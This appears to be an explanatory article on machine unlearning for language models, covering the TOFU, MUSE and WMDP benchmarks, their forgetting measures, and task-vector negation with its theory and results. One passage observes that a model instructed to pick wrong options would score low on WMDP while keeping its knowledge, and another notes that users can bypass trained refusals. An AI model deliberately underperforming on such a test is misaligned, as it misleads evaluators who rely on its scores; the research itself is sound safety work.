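# Task arithmetic and in-context instruction as ways to make language models forget specific information

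## What forgetting means for a language model and how it is measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Large language models learn to predict text by training on enormous collections of it. Along with grammar and general knowledge, they pick up private details, copyrighted passages and technical instructions, and they can reproduce some of this on request. Most unlearning methods train the model further, but two others need less computation. One computes a "task vector", the difference between two sets of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and subtracts it from the model's weights. The other leaves the weights unchanged and puts examples or instructions in the prompt. Whether either method makes a model forget depends largely on what "forget" means.

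### Why a model should forget, and why retraining is rarely affordable

The oldest motive for making models forget is privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover models trained on that data too. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as still very much open. California's privacy act gives a business 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90. Copyright is another motive, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles in training. A more recent motive is safety. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that users can bypass a model's trained refusals, but they can't extract dangerous knowledge that the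 model lacks.

The obvious way to make a model forget data is to delete the data from the training set and train a new model from scratch. Researchers commonly call this the gold standard of unlearning. But retraining discards all the earlier training, and thousands of people may ask for their data to be removed. A company could collect requests and retrain once for all of them, but deadlines limit how long it can wait. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks for deletion, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. If the law allows 30 days, the company must deal with Alice's data before Bob's request arrives.

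Retraining a model without certain records also doesn't guarantee that it will lose the information in them, because it may learn the same information from the remaining data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its developers included no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet the model can draw something very like him because the licensed images include people's own photographs of the character.

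### What exactly is to go

The *forget set* is the data whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* is the data whose influence should be kept. The *target model* has been trained on both. The *retrained model* has been trained only on the retain set and serves as the standard of perfect forgetting. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the task as finding, among the models a method can produce, the one whose output distribution is closest to that of the retrained model.

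The right score on questions about the forget set is therefore usually above zero. Lee and colleagues tested a model that had never seen a set of news articles, and it scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about them, presumably because some answers can be guessed and many of the model's answers share ordinary words with the correct ones. A model that scores 0 on the same questions has lost something besides the articles. Losing knowledge that the model was meant to keep is called *over-forgetting*.

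People use "forgetting" for at least three different goals, and success at one says little about the others.

- **Forgetting a behaviour.** A developer wants the model to stop writing insults, say. No particular document is at fault, and the natural test is how often the insults appear.
- **Forgetting particular training records.** A patient wants a medical file out of the model. The test is whether anyone can tell that the file was in the training data. If other documents state the same fact, the model may go on stating it, and the forgetting has still succeeded.
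- **Forgetting facts about a subject.** Here the model should be unable to answer questions about a person, a book or a pathogen, wherever it learned the answers. Removing one article and leaving the fact in place is a failure.

The last goal is the hardest to specify. Bogen and colleagues ask what someone would have to delete to make an image model forget Spiderman. The copyrighted pictures would certainly have to go, but it is unclear whether photographs of children in Halloween costumes would too. The scope can vary even for a single person. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, distinguish forgetting everything about someone ("entity level") from forgetting the answer to one question about them ("instance level"). There is little commercial practice to draw on. Ren and colleagues looked for a product that explicitly offered unlearning, to see what its users had to submit, and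 found none.

### Removal, suppression and who holds the weights

*Removal* means that nobody can get the information out of the model anymore, while *suppression* means that the model still holds the information but does not state it. In their survey, Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by which of the two their designers intend, classing task vectors as removal and examples in the prompt as suppression. However, the intention does not reliably predict the result. They conclude that the most common family of removal methods, which trains the model to make the forget set less likely, mostly suppresses the information.

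Suppression is sometimes enough. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google had to keep certain links out of the results on its European sites, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Another statute might require that the data's influence be removed, and a model that only withholds the information would not comply.

What a method has to achieve also depends on who might look for the information. Some users can only send queries through an interface (an API) to a model that a company runs on its own machines, and they see only the outputs. Others have the model's weights, because the developer published them or because they work for the developer. They can run the model without the company's prompt, inspect its internal activations and train it further.

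Whether a prompt can count as forgetting depends on whether unlearning is defined by the model's weights or by its outputs. Some definitions require the weights to be distributed like those of a retrained model. A prompt cannot satisfy these because it leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone who holds the weights can recover the original model by dropping the instruction. If the definition concerns only outputs and the user can only send queries, a prompt may in principle do as well as any other method. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) makes this case and observes that most benchmarks examine only outputs, which fits a user with query access. Subtracting a task vector changes the weights, so it could qualify under either definition, but it then has to withstand people who can change the weights again.

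Thaker and colleagues go further and argue that, for privacy, query access is the only case that matters, because a company can't recall weights it has already published and later unlearning is moot. That seems right for models already in circulation, but a developer who unlearns before publishing the weights still needs to remove the information from them. Thaker and colleagues also assume an "honest but curious" user, who asks plain questions and never tries to break the safeguard.

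### Three benchmarks

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses invented authors to avoid the problem of not knowing what a model was trained on. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 such authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs for each, 4,000 in all. They fixed birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other attributes in advance to keep the biographies distinct, because an early version without this step had produced many book titles containing "echoes" and "whispers". They then fine-tuned (briefly trained further) existing models on the whole set. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data. Since the models had no information about these authors before fine-tuning, producing the standard of perfect forgetting, a model retrained without the forget set, takes only another short fine-tuning run on the remaining authors.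 The test is somewhat artificial, because the knowledge to be forgotten is recent and comes from a single source.

MUSE uses real text and the same two-step design. Its News part randomly splits BBC articles from after August 2023 into forget, retain and hold-out sets, and no model trains on the hold-out set. In the Books part, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is articles from a Harry Potter fan encyclopedia, so a method has to make the model forget the novels but keep general knowledge of their world. Lee and colleagues chose base models that had not seen the material. They also measured how methods perform with larger forget sets and with several forgetting requests in a row.

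WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests factual knowledge of biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry with four-choice questions written by specialists. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions; the version in *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a common test framework by Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, has 3,668. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to or is closely related to the dangerous material, so that publishing them does little harm. Models learn this material in their original training, and the benchmark supplies no model retrained without it for comparison. The aim is instead to lower accuracy on WMDP, where blind guessing gives 25 per cent, while keeping scores unchanged on general tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

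Li and colleagues read a low WMDP score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They don't take a high score as proof that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. However, a model instructed to pick wrong options would also score low, even if it had the knowledge.

### The measures

TOFU's main measure starts from the *truth ratio*. For each question, take the average probability that the model assigns to several false answers and divide it by the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the true one, adjusting both for length. A value well below 1 means that the model favours the truth. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording. (Some later work turns the ratio round, so that a higher value means more knowledge.)

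*Forget quality* compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model on the forget set with those of the retrained model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of values came from the same distribution. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Many papers report the logarithm of forget quality, for which 0 is perfect. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about −11.8 across the three TOFU tasks for a model with about one billion weights before any unlearning. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference. The smallest task has 40 questions about 2 authors to compare, while the largest has 400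 about 20, so the same p-value is weaker evidence of forgetting on the smallest task.

*Model utility* measures how well the model retains other knowledge after forgetting. It combines three scores (the probability of the right answer, word overlap with it, and a rescaled truth ratio) on each of three question sets: the retained invented authors, real authors, and facts about the world. Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, or 9 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. One very low score reduces the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary average. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

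*Extraction strength* measures how little of a text someone has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If an answer has n tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model needs the first k of them, then

extraction strength = 1 − k/n.

A model that finishes a 20-token answer from its first 5 tokens has an extraction strength of 0.75. In the same tests by Cai and colleagues, extraction strength on the forget set averaged 0.726 for the target model and 0.064 for the retrained model.

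MUSE has separate measures for wording and for content. *Verbatim memorization* gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compares its continuation with the real one. *Knowledge memorization* scores its answers to questions about the forget set. Both use ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap, averaged over the items. The knowledge score is also computed on the retain set, where it measures utility.

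*Privacy leakage* rests on membership inference, a test that tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. Models usually find texts from their training less surprising than comparable new ones. The tester computes a surprise score for texts in the forget set and in the hold-out set, then summarizes how well the score separates them in a number called the AUC. At 0.5 the test does no better than a coin toss. Values towards 0 or 1 both mean that the two sets are easy to tell apart. If A is the AUC for the unlearned model and B the AUC for the retrained one, then

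privacy leakage = (A − B) / B,

which MUSE reports in per cent. Under its convention a strongly negative value means that the model still finds the forget set too familiar. A strongly positive value means that the method overshot and made the forget set abnormally surprising, which also gives away that someone has tampered with it. Lee and colleagues report the following values before any unlearning, and methods should move a model from the "target" column towards the "retrained" one.

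| | News, target | News, retrained | Books, target | Books, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorization | 58.4 | 20.8 | 99.8 | 14.3 |
| Knowledge memorization | 63.9 | 33.1 | 59.4 | 28.9 |
| Privacy leakage (%) | −99.8 | 0.0 | −57.5 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge of the retain set | 55.2 | 55.0 | 66.9 | 74.5 |

### A good score with the information still there

Carmen Montenegro, one of the invented authors in TOFU, mainly writes historical fiction. Suppose a model, asked for her genre after unlearning, gives a probability of 0.50 to "I don't know", 0.40 to historical fiction, and 0.01 to each of ten other genres. Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most likely answer. It would therefore reply "I don't know" every time, which shares no words with the correct answer, so a measure of word overlap would count the genre as forgotten.

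If the model instead draws its answers at random according to the probabilities, as chat services often do, someone who asks ten times has a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing the right genre at least once. Ignoring paraphrase and length, the truth ratio is 0.01/0.40, or 0.025, whereas it should be somewhere near 1 for a model that had never read about Montenegro. Maini and colleagues call the wrong greedy answer an "illusion of forgetting", and it is a large part of their argument for using several measures at once.

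The truth ratio can also miss knowledge that a model retains. If the probability of "historical fiction" also falls to 0.01, the ratio rises to 1, but the weights may still encode the fact in a form that a little further training would bring back. Dorna and colleagues test for this by retraining unlearned models on the forget set and checking whether their scores rise faster than those of a model new to the material. They use such tests to grade the measures themselves. They check how well each measure separates 30 models that had learned the TOFU facts from 30 that had not, and whether its results stay reliable when someone retrains an unlearned model or stores its weights at lower precision.

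Extraction strength scored highest of the twelve measures, with 0.85 out of 1 overall. The truth ratio separated the two groups best (0.95) but scored poorly under retraining (0.43). Most versions of membership inference also separated the groups well, but their results were among the least stable after retraining. These scores come from one small model on one benchmark. When *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the comparison on a model that also handles images, two word-overlap measures, BLEU and ROUGE-L, scored highest.

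## Subtracting a task vector from a model's weights

Task arithmetic is older than the three benchmarks above. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* as a general way to edit trained models, and forgetting was one of several uses they tried. Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in a direction that improves its performance on a task. When Ilharco and colleagues moved the weights in the opposite direction, the model usually became much worse at that task but changed little on other tasks.

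### The procedure

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. Negation then takes four steps.

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the unwanted data in the ordinary way.
2. Subtract each weight's value before fine-tuning from its value afterwards. The list of differences is the task vector: τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_before.
3. Multiply the task vector by a scaling coefficient λ and subtract the result from the model: θ_new = θ − λτ.
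4. Repeat the third step with several values of λ, test each model on held-out data, and keep one.

The first step teaches the copy more of what the model is supposed to forget, but the developer uses the copy only to find a direction and can then delete it.

In the last step, Ilharco and colleagues chose the largest λ that damaged the model's other abilities by no more than a fixed amount. For image classifiers, they tried 21 values from 0 to 1 and required the model to keep at least 95 per cent of its accuracy on a control task. For language models, they tried 11 values and limited how much worse the model could become at predicting ordinary text. Trying each new value takes some arithmetic and a test, but no further training.

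Suppose a model has three weights, (0.50, −1.20, 0.80), and fine-tuning on the unwanted data changes them to (0.70, −1.20, 0.50). The task vector τ is the change, (0.20, 0, −0.30). Subtracting half of it (λ = 0.5) gives (0.40, −1.20, 0.95). This lowers the first weight, which fine-tuning had raised, and raises the third, which fine-tuning had lowered. The second stays the same. The original, fine-tuned and edited models all lie on one straight line, and anyone who has τ and λ can recover the original weights exactly by adding λτ to the edited ones.

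The arithmetic works weight by weight, so both models need the same architecture. A task vector also takes up as much space as the model itself, so a company that wants to keep many of them needs a lot of storage. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) compress a collection of vectors in *Task Vector Bases* into a smaller set, which they can use to approximately rebuild any of the original vectors for subtraction.

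The task vectors discussed here are differences between stored weights. Some papers on prompting use the same term for a pattern of activations that arises inside a model when it reads examples in a prompt and exists only while the model is processing the text.

### Why subtraction raises the loss

A model's loss L on some data measures how badly it predicts them. For text it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. For small changes to the weights, a standard approximation gives the loss after negation:

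L(θ − λτ) ≈ L(θ) − λ τ·∇L(θ) + (λ²/2) τ·Hτ

The gradient ∇L(θ) contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The dot means multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding the products. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives, which are the rates at which each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. τ·Hτ is therefore the curvature of the loss along the task vector. The formula leaves out terms in λ³ and higher powers, so it becomes unreliable when λτ is large.

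Fine-tuning lowered L, the loss on the unwanted data, so the task vector τ points against the gradient and τ·∇L(θ) is negative. Subtracting τ therefore makes the first-order change in the loss positive. The second-order term adds to this increase if the loss curves upwards along τ, as it normally does near a trained model.

In *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) show that τ = −η∇L(θ) exactly when fine-tuning consists of one step of gradient descent on the whole dataset, with step size η. The second term then becomes λη times the squared length of the gradient, which cannot be negative. With more steps the equality holds only approximately, and it does not strictly apply to Adam, the family of training algorithms that Ilharco and colleagues used. On seven image datasets, however, Zhou and colleagues found that the first pass over the data contributed the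 largest share of the total gradient, and that the gradients from the first five passes pointed in much the same direction. Their experiments added task vectors, but the result about the direction of τ also applies to subtracting them.

The same formula, with the loss on the retain set in place of L, shows two ways negation can harm other knowledge. First, if fine-tuning on the unwanted data also made the model better at the retained data, subtracting τ makes it worse at the retained data than it was before fine-tuning. This is likely when the two sets are closely related. Second, the curvature term remains even if the sets are unrelated. A well-trained model is near a minimum of its loss on the retained data, where the gradient is close to zero but any movement along a curved direction increases the loss.

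The three-weight model can illustrate both effects. Let the gradient on the unwanted data be (−2, 0, 3) and the curvature of that loss along τ be 0.2. For the retained data, let the gradient be zero and the curvature along τ be 0.4. The approximation gives these changes in loss:

| λ | Weights | Change in loss, unwanted data | Change in loss, retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the fine-tuned copy) | 0.70, −1.20, 0.50 | −1.20 | +0.20 |
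| 0 (the original) | 0.50, −1.20, 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40, −1.20, 0.95 | +0.68 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 0.30, −1.20, 1.10 | +1.40 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10, −1.20, 1.40 | +3.00 | +0.80 |

Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 roughly doubles the forgetting but quadruples the damage. A small λ therefore does little damage relative to the forgetting it causes, but each further increase of the same size adds more damage than the last, which is why the method needs a limit on damage.

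Negation also has less effect when the model already knows the unwanted data almost perfectly. The loss on those data is then near its minimum and the gradient is close to zero, so further fine-tuning has no clear direction. Ilharco and colleagues found that the less a model gained from fine-tuning on a task, the less it lost when they subtracted the vector, and they list this as a limitation of the method. The same problem applies to TOFU's target model, which has just been fine-tuned on the forget set. This is one reason the choice of starting checkpoint matters.

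### The founding experiments

To test negation, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019, on internet comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 out of 1, then subtracted the resulting vector. The edited model wrote 1,000 texts from a provocative opening phrase, and an automatic classifier judged how many were toxic. To check for damage, the researchers measured the model's perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 16 corresponds to choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. These are the results for GPT-2 Large.

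| Model | Toxic texts (%) | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector applied | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | above 10¹⁰ |

Perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9, exactly the 0.5 points that the rule for choosing λ allowed, so the increase is little evidence of how well the method preserves the model's general performance. The drop in toxicity within that limit is more useful. Negation left both toxicity and perplexity lower than fine-tuning the model on inoffensive comments, the more obvious remedy. A random vector with the same length as the task vector in every layer had no effect. This fits the formula, because a random direction among hundreds of millions of weights is almost perpendicular to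 the gradient.

Subtraction reduced toxicity less in smaller models. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.3 to 1.8 per cent in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7 to 2.5 per cent in GPT-2 Small, where subtracting the random vector alone lowered it to 3.2 per cent. In a sample of 1,000 texts, the small model's fall from 37 toxic texts to 25 could well be chance, but the large model's fall from 48 to 8 is too big for that. A harder test counted only the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt. Toxicity fell there too, but Ilharco and colleagues saw considerable room for improvement on the most difficult prompts.

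The image experiments used CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with written descriptions. The eight tasks to forget included recognizing car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits and types of land in satellite photographs. The control task was ImageNet, a general test with 1,000 categories. In the largest version, ViT-L/14, negation reduced average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent and ImageNet accuracy from 75.5 to 72.9. The random vector also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on the eight tasks only to 60.9, so the task vector caused more than ten times as much forgetting for the same loss of general ability.

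The average hides large differences between tasks. Accuracy on SUN397, a set of everyday scenes, fell only from 68.3 to 50.8 per cent. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that these scenes overlapped too much with ImageNet, but removing the overlapping categories from the control task made little difference. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 76.4 to 2.7 per cent, whereas random guessing among the ten digits would score about 10 per cent. A model can score that far below chance only if its wrong answers depend on which digit is in the picture, so the edited model must still have been able to distinguish the digits to some extent. Judged against the retrained model, the edit overshot, and this result on its own is evidence of suppression more than of removal.

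These experiments all removed behaviours and skills, not facts. Writing fewer insults is a change in style, and reading digits is a general ability learned from thousands of pictures. Neither resembles forgetting one person's birthplace while remembering everyone else's. The experiment closest to a privacy request tried to make CLIP stop recognizing about a thousand celebrities in photographs. Negation worked less well on this task than on reading printed words in images. Ilharco and colleagues suggest, as noted above, that this was because fine-tuning had improved recognition only slightly, so the vector gave little direction. They did not test whether further training could bring back what the models had lost.

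### Gradient ascent as the comparison

Gradient ascent is the simplest alternative that changes the weights, and papers on unlearning commonly use it as a baseline. It runs ordinary training in reverse. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set and moves the weights uphill:

θ_next = θ + η∇L(θ)

*Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, a survey by Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), reports that gradient ascent usually produces excellent forgetting but severely damages a model's other abilities. In an extreme case, GPT-2 Large produced no toxic texts after gradient ascent, but its perplexity was above 10¹⁰ and it no longer produced usable language. CLIP ViT-L/14 was left with 16.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet.

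Subtracting a task vector is the same as gradient ascent when fine-tuning takes a single step. If τ = −η∇L(θ), as in the simple case that Zhou and colleagues analyse, then subtracting λτ means adding λη∇L(θ), which is one step of gradient ascent with step size λη. The two methods differ when training continues. Fine-tuning on the unwanted data raises p, the probability the model gives the target token. As p approaches 1, the loss −log p approaches its minimum of zero and the gradient shrinks, so fine-tuning slows down by itself and the task vector stays moderate in length. Gradient ascent lowers p instead. As p approaches 0, the loss grows without limit, and the gradient with respect to the logits stays close to its maximum size however wrong the model has already become.

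Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, prove a version of this for logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model. They show that the task-vector method converges, while gradient ascent does not because its gradient never drops below a positive constant. They infer that negation is less prone to over-forgetting in language models. This is plausible, but the proof does not extend to language models.

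The original comparison, however, put gradient ascent at a disadvantage. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ carefully for the task vector, but on the image tasks they ran gradient ascent for the same 2,000 steps as ordinary fine-tuning, without stopping it when the damage became too great. In an appendix, they gave gradient ascent an equivalent of λ by moving only part of the way from the original weights to the weights it produced. At the same accuracy on ImageNet, these models forgot more than those edited by negation. They recommend this variant when a model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly. The early evidence therefore suggests that negation is harder to overdo than gradient ascent, but it does not show that negation finds a better direction in which to move the weights.

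### What theory says about when negation works

Ilharco and colleagues offered a possible geometric explanation for why other skills survived. They compared task vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Vectors for different image tasks were usually nearly perpendicular, except when the tasks were related, such as the two datasets of satellite photographs or the three that involve reading digits. They speculated that nearly perpendicular vectors interfere little with one another. This can only be part of the explanation, because almost any two random vectors with that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, and the random vector still reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

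Other researchers had suggested that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model's output changes in proportion. Reversing the change in weights would then reverse the change in output. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested this by applying the same task vectors to a linear approximation of CLIP, in which the output changes in exact proportion to the weights. Accuracy on the individual tasks dropped clearly, so fine-tuning had relied on non-linear effects, contrary to the proposed explanation.

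In its place they proposed *weight disentanglement*. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ for the input x. For a single vector, disentanglement means that

f(x; θ − λτ) = f(x; θ) for every x outside the task's own data.

Ideally, subtracting a task vector changes the model's answers on that task and nowhere else, and when several vectors are applied, each affects only its own task's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far CLIP departs from this ideal by applying two vectors together and counting how often the prediction differed from the one obtained with the relevant vector alone. The predictions rarely differed near the original weights but often did when the vectors' coefficients rose above 1. They also found that this separation between tasks comes from pre-training. When they fine-tuned a model from random initial weights on eight tasks separately, accuracy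 averaged 48.5 per cent, but adding all eight vectors gave 5.5 per cent, hardly better than the untrained model's 5.3.

This work also produced a stronger method, which is to fine-tune the model in its linear form and then subtract the vector. Although linearity was not the explanation, linear models were more disentangled. With CLIP ViT-L/14, the method lowered average target accuracy to 7.9 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, and ImageNet accuracy was 72.5 per cent in both cases. The advantage was larger in the smallest model, where target accuracy was 10.9 per cent compared with 24.0 per cent.

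Disentanglement comes close to restating what it is meant to explain, since a model is disentangled exactly when task arithmetic works on it. It is still unclear why pre-training should produce disentanglement, and *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) looks for its source in both the pre-trained model and the way the vectors are built. The definition also assumes that different tasks have different inputs. This is true of digits and satellite photographs, but questions about the birthplaces of two authors differ only in a name, and the theory does not guarantee that a vector for one would leave the answer to the other unchanged.

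Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address related tasks in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*. They analyse a model that sorts inputs into two classes. It is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, but has only one layer. In each task, one pattern in the input determines the class, and a number α between −1 and 1 measures how similar the patterns of two tasks are. α is zero for unrelated tasks, positive for aligned tasks, and negative for contradictory tasks, where getting better at one makes the model worse at the other. They add to the model the vector for the task to keep, plus λ times the vector for the task to forget, so a negative λ subtracts the second vector.

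For unrelated tasks, they prove that any moderate subtraction leaves the first task intact and the model unable to do the second. The same holds for contradictory tasks within a certain range of λ. For aligned tasks the theorem offers no negative λ at all. It guarantees success only when the similarity is limited and the second vector enters with a small positive weight or none. (In this set-up the model never fully learned the second task to begin with, so a λ of zero can count as forgetting. That makes the theorem a better guide to collateral damage than to erasing something a model already knows.)

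Experiments with coloured digits followed the same pattern. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones in two versions of the task, which the colours made unrelated, aligned or contradictory. When the versions were unrelated, subtraction cut accuracy on the unwanted one to 50.3 per cent, which is chance, while accuracy on the other stayed at 95.0 per cent. When they were aligned, subtracting nothing worked best, and the model kept 90.5 per cent accuracy on the task it was meant to forget.

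A more recent paper, *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), tests negation on the skills of robot-control models, which turn camera images and spoken or written commands into movements.

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* found that negation could suppress one skill and spare another in only two of five pairs, both of which involved clearly distinct behaviours. In one of those pairs, the robot's success rate fell to zero on the unwanted skill and stayed at 90 per cent on the other. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about generative models. They credit task vectors with making a model forget the target and closely related inputs, but not with preserving everything else.

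Li and colleagues also ran a test on text with Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on the first two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter novel alone, with a scaling coefficient of 1. The ROUGE-L score of the model's continuations fell by 37 per cent for that novel, 35 per cent for the second Harry Potter novel, and 15 per cent for *Pride and Prejudice*. When they computed the vector with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation and here adjusted only 0.35 per cent as many parameters, the falls were 36, 24 and 14 per cent.

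The subtraction thus damaged the model's performance on the sequel almost as much as on the target book, and it even hurt performance on Jane Austen's work. This spillover would be welcome to a publisher who wants the model to forget the whole series, but it is a serious problem for the Books part of MUSE, where the novels to forget and the encyclopedia to keep are very closely related.

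## Which checkpoint the task vector is computed from

Ilharco and colleagues computed each task vector from a pre-trained model and subtracted it from that same model. In unlearning, the target model has usually already trained on the forget set, so the developer can compute the vector by fine-tuning either the target model itself or an older checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the model saw the data. The developer subtracts the vector from the target model in both cases, but the results can be very different.

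### Starting from the target model

Lee and colleagues started from the target model when they tested task vectors on MUSE. That model had already trained on the forget set for five passes. They trained a copy of it on the forget set for ten more, took the difference in weights and subtracted it. The task-vector baseline in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) follows the same recipe. On MUSE it achieved almost nothing:

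| | News, before | News, after | Books, before | Books, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorization | 58.4 | 57.2 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Knowledge memorization | 63.9 | 66.2 | 59.4 | 52.4 |
| Privacy leakage (%) | −99.8 | −99.8 | −57.5 | −57.5 |
| Knowledge of the retain set | 55.2 | 55.8 | 66.9 | 64.7 |

The only sizeable change is a 7-point fall in knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Even that is uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the new score (45.0 to 59.7) includes the old score. The retrained model scored 28.9.

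The introduction to the 2024 preprint nevertheless calls task vectors "especially effective" at removing both kinds of memorization and says that they sharply reduce the model's utility. The scores support neither claim. An appendix also lists a scaling coefficient of 512 for both parts of the benchmark, although the formula in the main text has no coefficient. Multiplying an ordinary fine-tuning vector by 512 would normally ruin a model, but these models barely changed, so either the vector was very small or the coefficient was not applied as a simple multiplier. The result is good evidence that this attempt failed, but weaker evidence about how well a carefully tuned vector from the target model could work.

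In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) include a table with a still worse result on News, where verbatim memorization rose from 57.9 to 77.4 after subtraction. But they do not list task vectors among the methods they implemented, so this may not be an independent test.

### Why further training may give a poor vector

The likely explanation is the near-zero gradient on memorized data, described in the previous section. This is an inference, because none of the papers discussed here reports measuring that gradient. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's logit (the raw score behind the probability) has size 1 − p. This is 0.90 at p = 0.10 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, ninety times smaller.

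A model with a single weight w can illustrate the consequence. Let its loss on the forget set be (1 − w)². Before it sees the data, w is 0 and the loss is 1. Training on the data moves w to 0.98, where the loss is 0.0004. Now compare the two starting points:

- **From the target model.** Further training moves a copy from 0.98 to 1.00, so the vector is 0.02. Subtracting it leaves the target model at 0.96 with a loss of 0.0016, and it still predicts the data almost perfectly.
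- **From the older checkpoint.** Training moves a copy from 0 to 0.98, so the vector is 0.98. Subtracting it returns the target model to 0, and the loss goes back to 1.

With a scaling coefficient of 49, the first vector would have the same effect as the second, but only because this model has one weight. In a model with billions of weights, further training also makes small changes that have little to do with the content of the forget set, and a large coefficient magnifies those too.

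The explanation fits Books better than News. The Books model could continue passages from the novels almost word for word, but the News model scored only 58.4 on the same test and should have had more to learn. The vector could also be long enough but mostly noise, rather than short. Lee and colleagues used the AdamW training algorithm for their other methods, and probably for this one. It scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient, so weak gradients can still produce steps of normal length.

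### Model State Arithmetic

In *Model State Arithmetic for Machine Unlearning*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) compute the task vector from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set.

1. Choose a checkpoint θ₀ from before the model trained on the forget set.
2. Fine-tune it on the forget set to get θ₁. The forget vector is τ_f = θ₁ − θ₀.
3. If a retain set is available, fine-tune θ₀ on a sample of it about as large as the forget set to get θ₂. The retain vector is τ_r = θ₂ − θ₀.
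4. Compute θ_new = θ_target − ατ_f + βτ_r, choosing α and β on held-out questions.

The compute required depends on the size of the forget set, not the whole training set. Developers normally save checkpoints in case training crashes. Some, including the makers of OLMo and Pythia, also publish them, so outsiders can use the method too. Going back to the old checkpoint would also remove the data, but the model would lose everything else it had learned since.

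In testing the method on TOFU, Rezaei and colleagues added their own measures to the usual ones because scores based on word overlap can mislead. One invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, writes French literature. A model never trained on text about him answered magical realism, and so did the unlearned model. The unlearned model's answer was wrong, as intended, but it scored 0.87 out of 1 for overlap with the true answer because the rest of the sentence was nearly the same.

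For the new measures, GPT-4o was shown the unlearned model's answer and picked the closest match in factual content from the true answer, the retrained model's answer and several false ones. A human checked 200 of these choices and agreed with 96 per cent. The first measure is how often GPT-4o did not pick the true answer, and the second is how often it picked the retrained model's answer.

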